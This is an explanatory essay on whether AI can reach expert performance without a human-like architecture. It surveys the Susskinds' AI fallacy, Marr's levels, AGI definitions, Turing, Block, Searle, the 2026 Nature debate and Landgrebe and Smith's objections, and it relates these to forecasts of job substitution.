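# Can machines reach human-level and expert performance without a human-like architecture, and what follows for forecasts of AI replacing skilled work?

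## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do what people use intelligence to do. Its researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such machines must work as people do. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have each defended versions of the claim that they need not. On this view, human cognitive competence is a capability that other kinds of systems can also have, so a machine could match the results of a radiologist or a tax adviser using methods that neither would recognise. This claim matters for employment forecasts because, if it is true, the fact that machines do not think like the person who holds a job does not show that the job is safe.

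The opposite intuition is common among people with long training. A doctor who is asked how she reached a difficult diagnosis will mention judgement and experience. She sees nothing like these in a computer, and concludes that a computer could not have made the diagnosis. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, traces much of the quarrel over AI to what people pay attention to. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, he separates "process-thinkers", who want to know how AI works, from "outcome-thinkers", who care about what it can accomplish. He gives the linguist Noam Chomsky as an example of the first and Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, as an example of the second. The distinction doesn't settle the quarrel, because how a system works is often good evidence about where it will fail.

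### The AI fallacy

In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), Richard Susskind and his son Daniel, an economist, call the doctor's inference the AI fallacy, the mistaken belief that a machine can reach expert level only by replicating how human specialists think. They draw the lesson from an error of the 1980s, when Richard Susskind worked on legal "expert systems", programs that held a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. Researchers built these systems by asking a specialist how he solved a problem and writing his explanation into the program. The Latent Damage System of 1988, built this way, drew on the Oxford lawyer Phillip Capper's knowledge of a 1986 British statute. It told users whether the statute applied to them and when their time to sue had run out.

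The method could capture only what experts could explain. Much expert knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot put it into words, and researchers inferred that machines could not do tasks that depend on it. IBM's Deep Blue showed that this inference was false for chess when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by examining far more moves than a person can. Daniel Susskind, in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls the earlier researchers "purists", who modelled machines on people, and their successors "pragmatists", who ask only how well a machine does the task.

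Patrick Winston, one of the early AI researchers, once wrote to the Susskinds that "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us". Still, according to The World's profile, *Patrick Winston*, he believed that better AI would come from teaching computers to think more like humans and not from more powerful processing. The two positions are compatible, because the human way of being smart may be the best one to aim at even if there are others.

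The Susskinds' argument is strong against the belief that machines must copy human experts to match them, because a single machine that does an expert's task in a non-human way shows that copying is unnecessary for that task. It does not show that a non-human way exists for every task, or that engineers will find it soon. Susskind (2017) argues more generally in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* that the rules a machine could follow outnumber the rules people do follow. This is right, and it removes one reason for ruling out the automation of some tasks. But it also means there are more procedures to search through, and most of them are useless.

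Professionals most often name judgement as the faculty machines lack. The Susskinds reply that clients want judgement because they need help with uncertainty, and that in many cases a machine can plainly handle uncertainty better than a person. This argument fits someone with a suspicious mole, who wants a correct answer, better than it fits a defendant awaiting sentence, who also wants a person to weigh the case and answer for the decision. A more accurate estimate does not meet that second need.

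The mole example comes from the Susskinds. They cite a Stanford system that classifies photographs of skin lesions as accurately as leading dermatologists, and describe it as hunting through 129,450 past cases for similarities. That description is loose, because the system is a neural network, which uses past cases in training to set its internal connections and does not look them up afterwards. Nobody wrote the procedure it follows, so it takes investigation to tell whether that procedure resembles a dermatologist's.

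### Three senses of "human-like architecture"

A system's architecture is how it organises information processing, and it can be human-like in several senses. In the sense closest to the AI fallacy, a machine is human-like when its makers copied its design from the brain's wiring or from an expert's account of her reasoning. The Latent Damage System, unlike Deep Blue, was human-like in this sense. Artificial neural networks fall somewhere between. They consist of simple units with weighted connections, an idea their inventors took from neurons. People often call them "brain-inspired", as the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes, but they may not closely resemble actual brain circuits.

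Architecture can also mean the organisation that a network develops in training, which its designers did not choose. A network whose design owes little to the brain might still develop procedures like ours, because the same problem favours the same solution. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives some reason to take this seriously. Cognitive scientists had treated certain behaviour as evidence that human minds manipulate symbols by rule, and modern neural networks now behave in similar ways. The paper concludes that the behaviour was weaker evidence about people than it had seemed, which is more cautious than concluding that the networks have acquired symbolic procedures of their own.

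The widest sense includes a body and a social life. In a lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counted the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research, citing as examples some estimates of the computing power a machine would need to match a brain (Mitchell (2022)). Discover magazine illustrates the objection with the example of landing from a jump. The structure of a person's body absorbs much of the impact, while a robot often has to measure the angles of its limbs and joints and calculate how to cushion the landing. It is unclear how far this applies to office work. A body probably matters little for preparing a tax return, though it may matter a good deal for calming a frightened patient.

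The AI fallacy is the mistaken belief that engineers must copy people to build machines that perform as well as people do. Rejecting this belief leaves open whether a successful machine will turn out to be human-like inside, and whether some tasks require a body or a place in society.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, supplied terms for describing this kind of partial likeness. He proposed that a full explanation of any information-processing system has three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out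 the steps. An early version, in Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels, which he called nearly independent. He held that the problem determines the nature of the computation, while the mechanisms depend on the available hardware.

One of Marr's examples was a cash register, which solves the problem of addition. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their items go through in, which corresponds to a law of arithmetic. A clerk who adds decimal digits on paper and a till that adds in binary solve the same problem with different procedures and materials. Two systems can also share a procedure and differ only in material. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions algorithms that might run as Python code on a MacBook, as C++ on a PC, or through a person who sorts index cards by hand. The same paper objects that Marr's lowest level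 combines a system's causal structure, the functions of a living organism and the organism's interactions with its environment, so anyone who thinks that bodies matter will want to divide that level.

In Marr's terms, the claim is that a machine can compute the same thing as an expert with a different procedure and in different material. A test can support this only for the inputs it included. Two procedures may give the same answers on a thousand cases and different answers on the next, and knowing the procedures themselves, Marr's algorithmic level, helps in guessing where they will differ.

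### How a large language model differs from a brain

Most current forecasts are based on large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Each model starts as a generic neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that have no useful values at first. Developers split a vast amount of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and run stretches of it through the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across all the text.

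Ku and colleagues stress that a language model learns its algorithms and representations in training, and that these have no obvious location in the network. Nobody programs the rules of grammar or chemistry into it. Developers usually follow this with training by reward, in which people or automatic checks score the model's answers and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

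A brain differs from a language model at each of Marr's levels. It consists of living cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. It learns while it acts, from its senses and from consequences, and stores new experience as it goes. It gets far less language than a model does. Evolution shaped it for survival and reproduction rather than for predicting text. Brains and models are alike in that nobody wrote down their procedures in advance.

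A model's training objective affects its behaviour. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, a model of 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because the number 30 is more common in text. Later models may well have lost this weakness, but it is a clear case of a procedure unlike a person's, because it succeeds on one task and fails on a nearly identical one, whereas a person who can count to 30 can count to 29. GPT-4 also resembled people in some ways, such as making probability judgements that broke the rules of probability theory in much the same pattern as people's do.

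### Human-level intelligence and expert performance

Human-level intelligence, in the ordinary sense, is the ability to do about the same range of cognitive tasks as people, about as well as they do. Researchers have proposed different, more exact definitions, often under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In mathematical form, the intelligence of an agent π is

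Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, V is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment (on a scale from 0 to 1), and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so that simple environments count for more. Nothing in the formula refers to how the agent works. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of various capacities, possibly including some that humans lack. The price of this generality is that nobody can calculate the quantity exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that a practical test is not straightforward to build from it. Nor does the scale have a mark for "human".

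*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of mental testing. Ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each count for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what one has just learned.

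Architecture matters under this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a machine has the underlying human abilities, and they discount workarounds, such as giving a model a huge stretch of text to make up for its lack of lasting memory. A model that did a month's work perfectly with the help of written notes could therefore fall short of AGI on their scale, though that might not matter to an employer. They say that the score does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also finds that the definition does not settle whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

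OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, without a list of abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has since shifted its emphasis towards more immediate questions, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the definition remains a standard reference. It is the definition most closely tied to employment, but it is hard to apply because someone has to decide which work counts as valuable and what it means to outperform a person at it.

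Expert performance is narrower than any of these. A machine has it on a task when its results are as good as those of people trained and paid to do it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes an earlier scheme, "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, which separates depth, or performance on specific tasks, from breadth across tasks. Expert performance is a matter of depth, so a machine may have it on hundreds of tasks and still lack the breadth of an ordinary adult. It can also have that breadth without being an expert at anything.

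### From possibility to substitution

A task is one unit of work with its own output, such as a contract review or a diagnosis, and a job is a bundle of tasks that one person holds. The Susskinds complain that talk of whole jobs leads people to picture a robot replacing a professional all at once, when technology in fact changes which tasks professionals do. Substitution occurs when a machine does a task or job that an employer or client used to pay a person to do. Ability alone is not enough for substitution, because a machine may complement the professional by making her faster, and society may keep a task from machines that could do it. The Susskinds ask whether anyone would be comfortable with systems that pass life sentences or decide to turn off life support.

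A forecast of substitution therefore has to answer four questions, in order. Is it possible for a machine to do the work to the required standard? Would that take more of the present methods, a closer copy of the brain or something not yet invented? When will machines reach that standard by that route? When will employers use them? Each answer depends on the ones before it, and the relevant evidence changes from philosophy and mathematics, to tests and trends, to observation of workplaces.

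Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that machines can in principle do a certain job, 0.5 that some approach will have succeeded by a given year if they can, and 0.4 that employers will have adopted the machine by then if it has. Her probability of substitution by that year is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the argument against the AI fallacy convinces her that machines can certainly do the job in principle, that probability rises only to 0.20. It would rise further if she also decided that having many workable designs makes early success more likely, but she would need separate evidence for that.

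## Whether behaviour alone shows intelligence

If a machine can match an expert without working like one, the obvious way to tell when it has done so is to watch what it does. Philosophers have argued since 1950 about how much that can prove. Most of them want to know whether a machine that behaves intelligently must be intelligent. Their thought experiments also bear on an employer's concern, which is whether the machine will go on doing good work, though not always in the way the philosophers intended.

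### Turing's test of conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) set aside the question "Can machines think?" because he thought it too unclear to discuss. Answering it from the ordinary meaning of the words, he said, would amount to taking an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a party game. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Because the players only type, the machine's voice and appearance do not count against it.

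Turing recognised that a machine might lose the imitation game because its thinking was very different from a person's. He called this objection very strong, but thought nobody need worry about it if a machine did play well. Success in the game is therefore much stronger evidence of intelligence than failure is of its absence. He also wanted to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, which is largely true of today's neural networks.

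Turing had a mathematical reason for thinking that the material did not matter. With a suitable program and enough storage and speed, a digital computer can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states. Brains and computers both use electricity, but he considered this a superficial likeness because Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. He conceded that the nervous system does not move between distinct states, but doubted that an interrogator could take advantage of the difference.

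Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions, but it took seventy-five. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the real people, according to the university's Erika Johnson.

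The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson made the best-known objection of Turing's day when he refused to accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing answered that the oral examination is already a version of his game, used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examination works because the examiner can ask about things the student did not prepare.

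### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Turing offered a test but no theory of what mental states are. Functionalists supplied a theory by defining a mental state in terms of its causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is whatever state results from injury and leads a creature to believe that it is hurt, to want relief and to nurse the wound. Anything that plays this role is pain, just as any device that catches mice is a mousetrap. Behaviourists define mental states by outward behaviour alone, but functionalists also count other states inside the creature among the causes and effects.

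Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, gave the standard argument for this way of thinking in 1967. He was arguing against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam pointed out that many animals, from people to birds and octopuses, seem to feel pain although their nervous systems differ greatly. If one kind of mental state can occur in many kinds of physical system, a property philosophers call multiple realizability, it cannot be identical to any one kind of brain state. Putnam extended the argument to imaginary cases, such as silicon androids, which seem capable of pain although they have nothing like our brain states.

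Going from octopuses to androids is a large step. Octopuses and people both have living nerve cells that evolution shaped, so pain in both shows only that some differences in physical make-up do not matter. Putnam later extended the idea, and used it against functionalism, by arguing that systems in different computational states can also share a mental state. This later thesis is closer to the claim about machines and experts, because Deep Blue differed from Kasparov in its procedure as well as its material.

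Critics of the argument have asked whether the shared state is really the same. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim accepted that pain in general could not be identical to a single physical state, but held that pain in each type of creature could be. Patricia Churchland and other philosophers of science had used temperature to show that such identities can hold case by case. In a gas, temperature is the average energy of the moving molecules. It is something slightly different in a solid, and even a vacuum can have a temperature, yet physicists have explained it in physical terms in each case. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, others, including Kim in earlier work, suggested that the various cases might share a physical property.

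The most thorough criticism comes from Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They argue that philosophers have relied on loose ideas of "same" and "different", and they set four conditions for two things to be multiple realizations of a kind: one scientific classification puts them together, another separates them, the features that separate them are among those that make them members of the kind, and they differ by more than the ordinary variation within the kind. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two corkscrews with slightly different handle lengths fail the fourth, because length matters to a corkscrew but small differences in it are ordinary variation between individuals.

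Polger and Shapiro conclude that the evidence for widespread multiple realization, including the evidence from artificial intelligence, is "much weaker than is commonly supposed". If they are right, creatures that share a mental capacity in this strict sense may also have to share more inner structure than Putnam thought.

How much this criticism damages the claim about machines depends on how narrowly one describes the capacity. Deep Blue and Kasparov seem to meet all four conditions for the kind "plays chess at championship level", because their different ways of choosing moves are what make them good. They would not both fit the narrower kind "chooses moves as Kasparov does, at his speed and with his typical mistakes", and a machine that did would probably need something like his mental organisation. Employers usually care about the broad kind. A client wants a correct tax return and does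 not mind whether the preparer gets tired as an accountant does. The criticism is therefore more serious for functionalism as a theory of the mind than for forecasts of expert performance.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would give sensible replies to everything anyone could type to it and argued that, odd as it seems, the machine would not be intelligent.

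Turing's test depends on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock phrases, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. To remove the dependence on a judge, Block first considered a stricter definition, under which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

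Block then imagined a team of programmers with unlimited time. They list every conversation that a person could type in an hour, keep those in which everything one party says is sensible, and record them on tape. For that party, they might choose the replies his Aunt Bertha would have given. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

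This machine meets the strict definition, yet Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of those games is no evidence of the player's own ability.

Block argues that at least one kind of inner process, retrieving stored responses, does not amount to intelligence however good the results are, though many other kinds might. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. He admits that he cannot say exactly what retrieval lacks, beyond a certain richness of processing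 that may have to do with general principles of learning and problem-solving.

### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words and consider passages of 1,000 words, about two pages. Each position can hold any of the 10,000 words, so the number of possible passages is

10,000^1,000 = (10^4)^1,000 = 10^4,000.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a complete table with one entry per atom would need 10^3,920 universes. Most of these passages are gibberish, but leaving them out would not make the table fit in one universe. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2^1,000 passages, or about 10^301. Block considered a similar objection, with an estimate of 10^1,500 strings for an hour's conversation.

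Training on 10^13 words exposes a language model to at most 10^13 passages of this length, a negligible share of those a user could type. The model also has far fewer weights than a table of replies to all possible passages would have entries. So when it replies sensibly to new passages, it cannot be looking up a stored reply to each one. It must have compressed its training data into something smaller that also applies to new passages.

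It is still unclear how good that compression is, and this cannot be worked out from the arithmetic. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) reports an argument that people form compact abstractions, while language models mostly hold a vast collection of "special cases" and reuse patterns from them. The paper gives this as one reason why larger models of the present type are unlikely to reach human-level intelligence. A model that relied on special cases would still be very different from a lookup table, but it would handle unfamiliar problems less well than one that had found the general rule. Block suggested that a limited number of stored conversations, combined with the sort of trick Weizenbaum used, might do as well as most people in a Turing test.

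The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that the size of the table doesn't matter. In the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, he says the example makes a conceptual point, that an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, and that how large such a system must be is a separate question. He adds that language models prove it need not be larger than the visible universe. Block had already replied similarly that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every logically possible case, so a single counterexample refutes it even if that counterexample could never be built.

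Maudlin is right that intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different things, because the table is conceivable. But his remark about language models assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what his opponents deny, and the table does not support that assumption. The table shows that good answers can come from mere storage, while the arithmetic shows that a language model's good answers to new questions do not. Someone who wants to show that the model is unintelligent therefore has to identify a fault other than mere storage.

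### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the American philosopher John Searle (1980) believed he had found a fault in every program. He was writing about programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he did not, although the story does not include this fact.

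Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the batches are a story, background information and questions, or that the symbols he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's, yet he would understand nothing of the story. Searle argued that a computer running these rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

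Searle's example avoids the storage problem in Block's, because the rules can be as compact and ingenious as anyone likes. Its weak point is the inference that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because Searle doesn't. His critics replied that he is only a part of the system, and that the system of man, rulebook and paper does understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the steps in his head, so that the whole system would be in him, and he still would not understand. But a critic can hold that the memorised program amounts to a second reader, who shares his brain and whose knowledge he has no access to. Searle considered this too, and objected that the second reader knows only which squiggle follows which. Whether it knows more than that is the point in dispute, since it also gives the right answer about the hamburger. Behaviour is identical by stipulation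 in the thought experiment, so no further behaviour can settle the dispute.

Searle wrote that brains are machines, so he accepted that some machines can think. He considered it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could produce understanding, like the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes much further, claiming that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems such an intelligence would have to copy. It therefore denies that machines could even behave intelligently, which Searle granted.

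### The 2026 exchange in Nature

The old dispute returned in February 2026, when *Nature* published a Comment by four academics at the University of California San Diego. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does, writing that "The evidence is clear". They define a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They require both breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in fields as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

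They sort the evidence into three tiers. According to Johnson, the lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the next includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They hold that leading language models have met the lower two, and that few people reach the highest. Their main argument is that we call other people intelligent without looking inside their heads, so it is unfair to demand this of machines.

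Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that language models invent facts by pointing out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. They compare a model that acts only on request to the Oracle of Delphi, which needed no goals of its own to give accurate answers. They argue that needing huge amounts of training data does not make a model less intelligent, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. They also note that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and no one doubted his mind.

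The chess comparison works for skill at chess, but general intelligence plausibly includes the ability to pick up new skills, and slow learning is direct evidence about that ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites the computer scientist François Chollet's argument that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Daniel Story, another participant in the Daily Nous discussion, noticed that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They begin with the tasks that people can do, then call it bias towards humans when critics count tasks that involve moving a body. Leaving out physical tasks may do little harm to forecasts of office work, but it excludes much of what nurses and plumbers do.

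*Nature* also published replies, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They mention a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. They add that models and human raters often agreed about which news sources were reliable but used different criteria.

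The pigeons generalised to new photographs, which a lookup table cannot do, but they still fell far short of the ability that the same answers would suggest in a person. Testing a wide range of tasks partly addresses this problem, since no pigeon can sort photographs, draft a contract and prove a theorem. The more varied the tasks a system does well, the harder it is to explain each success by a separate narrow trick, though it is difficult to say how varied they must be. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that higher benchmark scores do not show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because the benchmarks do not test for all of them. On this view, a system might score well on many benchmarks and still lack some of those requirements.

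Alfredo Vannacci's letter *AI and the human mind* (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines altogether, arguing that human minds and language models are not black boxes of the same sort. We do not fully understand how minds produce behaviour, and we have no rival explanation that does without intelligence. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. Vannacci holds that this already explains the output, so we need not add intelligence to the explanation. To establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that the known mechanism could not account for the behaviour alone. Searle made much the same point when he wrote that we would stop ascribing a mind to a robot once we could account for its behaviour without one.

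No physical system could pass Vannacci's test, because every physical system's behaviour follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the test would imply that people aren't intelligent either. Block describes one form of functionalism as the attempt to analyse mental processes into steps as mechanical as a computer's basic operations. On such a view, finding the mechanism behind intelligence explains it and is not evidence against it.

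We also know less about the mechanism than Vannacci suggests. "Predicts the next token" describes what developers trained the model to do. In Marr's terms, this is a computational-level description, which does not specify the steps by which the model reaches a correct diagnosis. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Comment, concedes as much about his own side when he tells Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". The letter is right that we know something about where language models came from and should use that knowledge, though Maudlin makes the point better.

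### How a system was made as evidence

Maudlin describes the judgement that someone is intelligent as an inference to the best explanation. When we see a person do something clever, we conclude that she did it roughly as we would, partly because we know that she has a human brain, grew up, went to school and is not reading answers off a phone. He compares this to recognising fruit in a grocer's shop, where a glance is enough, but would not be if we knew that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. Wanting a closer look at a machine that engineers built to produce human-sounding text is therefore not prejudice.

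The same behaviour can be strong evidence of competence in one case and weak evidence in another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an assessor starts with a probability of 0.5 that a candidate is competent in law, and the candidate then writes a fluent legal memorandum. A competent person would manage this 95% of the time and an incompetent one perhaps 5% of the time, so the odds of competence rise by a factor of 19 and the probability rises to 0.95. Now suppose the candidate is a model trained on millions of legal documents, which might write a fluent memorandum 90% of the time even without competence in law. The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.06, and the probability rises to 0.51.

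Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, similarly argues that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then judge it by those signs. This is true of fluency, but less true of a result that someone can check independently, such as a proof of a previously unproved theorem. Training on human text makes a false proof that reads well quite likely, but it does not make a correct new proof likely unless the model has acquired some ability to construct one. Answering Maudlin's point therefore requires looking for behaviour that would be surprising if the system were only imitating. Chen and colleagues' appeal to fairness does not remove this need, because we rely on what we know of how other people came to be as they are when we judge them.

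### What an employer needs

None of the thought experiments gives an employer a reason to keep a human worker. Block's table would do customer service very well. Searle's room answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker, so a firm could use it to summarise stories in Chinese. Both philosophers assume perfect output and then ask what is missing, but what is missing does not affect the work. A machine can replace a worker only if its output is good enough, often enough, at a price the employer will pay, and understanding matters only if it affects the output or the price.

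Some work is an exception, such as sentencing a defendant who wants a person to weigh his case. Salvaggio contrasts writing code, where a program either runs or does not, with consoling a lonely person, where a machine can supply the words but not the company. How many jobs are like this depends on what customers want, and some may be satisfied with the words.

The thought experiments also differ from real decisions in assuming perfect output. Block's strict definition covers every remark that anyone might make, while a real test covers only a sample. If a machine makes no errors on 300 cases drawn at random from the work it will do, an employer can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a machine with a 1% error rate would get through 300 cases without a mistake only about 5% of the time. The employer does not need to know how the machine works. But the calculation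 applies only while the work still resembles the sample, and work changes, for example when tax law is amended or patients arrive with a disease that was not in the test.

How a machine works is evidence of how it will perform on cases it has not been tested on. For example, two devices might multiply whole numbers from 0 to 99, one by looking up the answer in a stored table of all 10,000 products and the other by long multiplication. Their answers within that range are identical, so they are equally good for anyone who needs only those products. But the first cannot multiply 100 by 7, and anyone who had looked inside it would have known this in advance.

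We make this kind of prediction about human experts without noticing. A medical examination covers a tiny part of medicine, but we trust a doctor who passes it with the rest because people who can answer those questions can generally do the other things too. That pattern comes from how people learn, and a machine that uses a different procedure may not share it, as GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 showed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues refer to research in which medical AI models stayed accurate after testers removed key information, yet became unstable when the cases changed slightly. A model that names the right disease without the evidence for it must be relying on something else, perhaps a clue in the wording of the question, and a hospital could not count on that clue being there.

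Well-chosen behavioural tests can reveal some of this. Removing the evidence and Turing's oral examination both look for a case in which the suspected shortcut and the real skill would give different answers. But the tester has to suspect the shortcut first, and it helps to know something about how the system works. How much an employer needs such knowledge depends on how quickly mistakes come to light. A programmer can run a machine's code within a minute and discard it if it fails. A missed tumour may not show for years, so a hospital that waited for the results would discover the machine's weakness only after patients had been harmed.

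## Arguments that machines, or today's machines, cannot get there

Some philosophers and scientists argue that no machine will ever match people across the full range of what they do. Others argue only that machines of the present design will not. If machines can never do a job, a forecast should put the probability of substitution at zero in every year, but if only the present design falls short, substitution is delayed until someone finds a better one, which might take two years or fifty.

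### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim, that no program can reproduce human intelligence, however fast the computer. They defend it in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* and again in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. Computers run algorithms, they argue, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, which exchanges energy with its environment, evolves, and behaves differently in different contexts. Mathematics can model such systems only in part and for limited purposes. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument does not assume a soul.

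They explain the difficulty through the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. In a bottle of water at rest, each molecule is equally likely over time to be anywhere in the bottle, so the history of one molecule would show how all of them spread out. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average over many players grows each round by a factor of

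½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which is a gain of 5%. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds. That is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the average.

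Machine learning relies on averages too. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but that average predicts its error on future cases only if both come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in the future as in the past. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic and never meet this condition, so a low error on past data does not guarantee a low error on future cases.

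Non-ergodicity is not enough to establish this conclusion, because the gamble is non-ergodic and two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith fairly warn that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems, but their case then rests on a further claim, that real complex systems lack lasting patterns for a model to learn. Medicine and law exist as professions partly because many patterns do last. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a machine will fail. Much of what doctors learned before 2020 applied to patients with covid, though they had no guarantee that it would.

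Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain, unlike machines, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". This overstates human ability, since people prepare for years to do expert work and often do badly in unfamiliar circumstances.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer two arguments that machines must be able to do what brains do. One starts from 1989 theorems showing that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. The argument is that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network must be able to produce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly reply that the theorems do not show that training would find this network, and that they assume a fixed function. Life, they argue, keeps presenting new kinds of situation.

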